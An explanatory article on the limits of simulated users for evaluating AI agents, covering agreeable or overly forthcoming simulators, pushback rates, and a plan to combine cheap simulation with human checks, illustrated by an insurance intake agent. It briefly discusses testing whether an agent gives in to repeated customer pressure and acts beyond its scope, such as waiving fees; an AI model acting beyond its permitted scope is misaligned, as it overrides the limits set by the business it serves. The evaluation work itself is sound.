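A simulated user can seem real to readers and still be a poor stand-in because it accepts anything. In *SWE-Together*, annotators saw a real user's session next to a simulated one and picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, close to chance. In one of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' undamaged replays, the user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the images, and another supplied only text prompts for an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

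### What happens to questions, scope and summaries

Simulated users who volunteer facts make an agent's questioning look better. When Jain and Sandhu's simulated users revealed too much, the agent asked an average of 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls in conversations where it succeeded. If the simulated customer mentions the plumber's visit unprompted, an intake agent that never asks about an inspection can still include the visit in its summary. The evaluator should credit the agent for a planted fact only if the simulator revealed it in answer to the agent's question, and should rerun any conversation in which the simulator volunteered it.

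A mild user puts little pressure on the agent to go beyond its scope. One participant in the Carnegie Mellon study asked, "why can't you just waive the fees", while simulators more often politely suggested an alternative. If a simulated customer accepts "an adjuster decides" at once, the test won't show whether the agent would give in at the third request.

But simulated users can also push back more often than real ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' next messages in chatbot conversations with simulated ones. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. GPT-6 Luna, one of the five simulators tested, pushed back after 27.1% of each kind. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less than real users. Model judges labelled all the reactions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

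Luna seemed to react mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a position that a judge considered wrong, Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In the intake conversation, the real customer answered "you should be covered" with "That's a relief." A simulator like Luna might instead object that the policy excludes slow leaks, giving the agent a chance to correct itself that it didn't get with the real customer. Prompting may not be enough to prevent this. When Huang told Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew, its objection rate fell only to 41%.

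To test scope adherence, the insurer could specify in the simulated customer's brief how hard to press the agent, for example by having the customer ask about payment three times and mention the cost of the floor. It could check its records of real conversations to see how often customers press that hard.

Tidy statements are also easier to summarise, though none of these studies measured the effect on summaries. People's messages in the Carnegie Mellon study contained fragments and corrections. One participant gave a reservation number, said it was the wrong one, and later supplied another, so a summary would have to keep the right number. A simulated customer might write, "My neighbour thinks the leak began in June, but I first saw water last weekend," which makes the conflict explicit. The real customer gave the two dates two turns apart and didn't mention that they conflicted.

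A summary test doesn't need a live user. The summary comes after the customer's last message, so the insurer can have each version of its agent summarise the same real recordings. This would preserve the untidiness of real customers, but it wouldn't show how well an agent summarises conversations shaped by its own questions.

### Test widely with simulators, then check with people

Simulators remain useful because they are cheap, fast and easy to rerun. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on 909 conversations between people and nine language models, in which people solved maths problems or wrote documents. Their best simulators, which used profiles of the users, cost less than 3% as much as the human evaluation. Across groups of similar conversations, the rank correlation between the resulting ratings and people's ratings was 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for documents, compared with 0.61 and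 0.55 without profiles. However, the profiles came from the same human conversations that the simulators were meant to reproduce, so the simulators might do worse with new users.

The Brazilian bank Nubank uses simulated customers to decide which versions of its support agent to test with real customers. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, first checked the simulator on four versions that had already served customers. The simulator ranked the best and worst correctly but swapped the middle two. A simpler simulator, built only from prompts, ranked the best version last. Even in the better simulator, the customers wrote far too much. They wrote 50 words or fewer in 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers.

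The bank then tested 29 configurations of its agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, chose one and improved its prompt. In a live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. This shows that an imperfect simulator can help to find a better agent. The researchers report no live trials of the configurations rejected in simulation, so it's unclear how many of those were good. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

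Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon recommend a similar division of labour. Researchers can use simulators to compare many agents, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The researchers should then report whether the ranking and main conclusions still hold. Agreement between several simulators makes a result more credible, but they may all share the same faults.

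For example, the insurer could run ten versions of its intake agent through 300 simulated claims each, using two simulators from different developers. People could then try the best three versions on 60 of those claims. Sixty claims would be too few to confirm a difference of five percentage points, but they could expose a badly wrong ranking or a difficulty that no simulated customer had raised. The participants should include older people, speakers of different dialects and some people who have made a water claim. If the insurer uses their conversations to improve the simulator, it needs different people for the next check.
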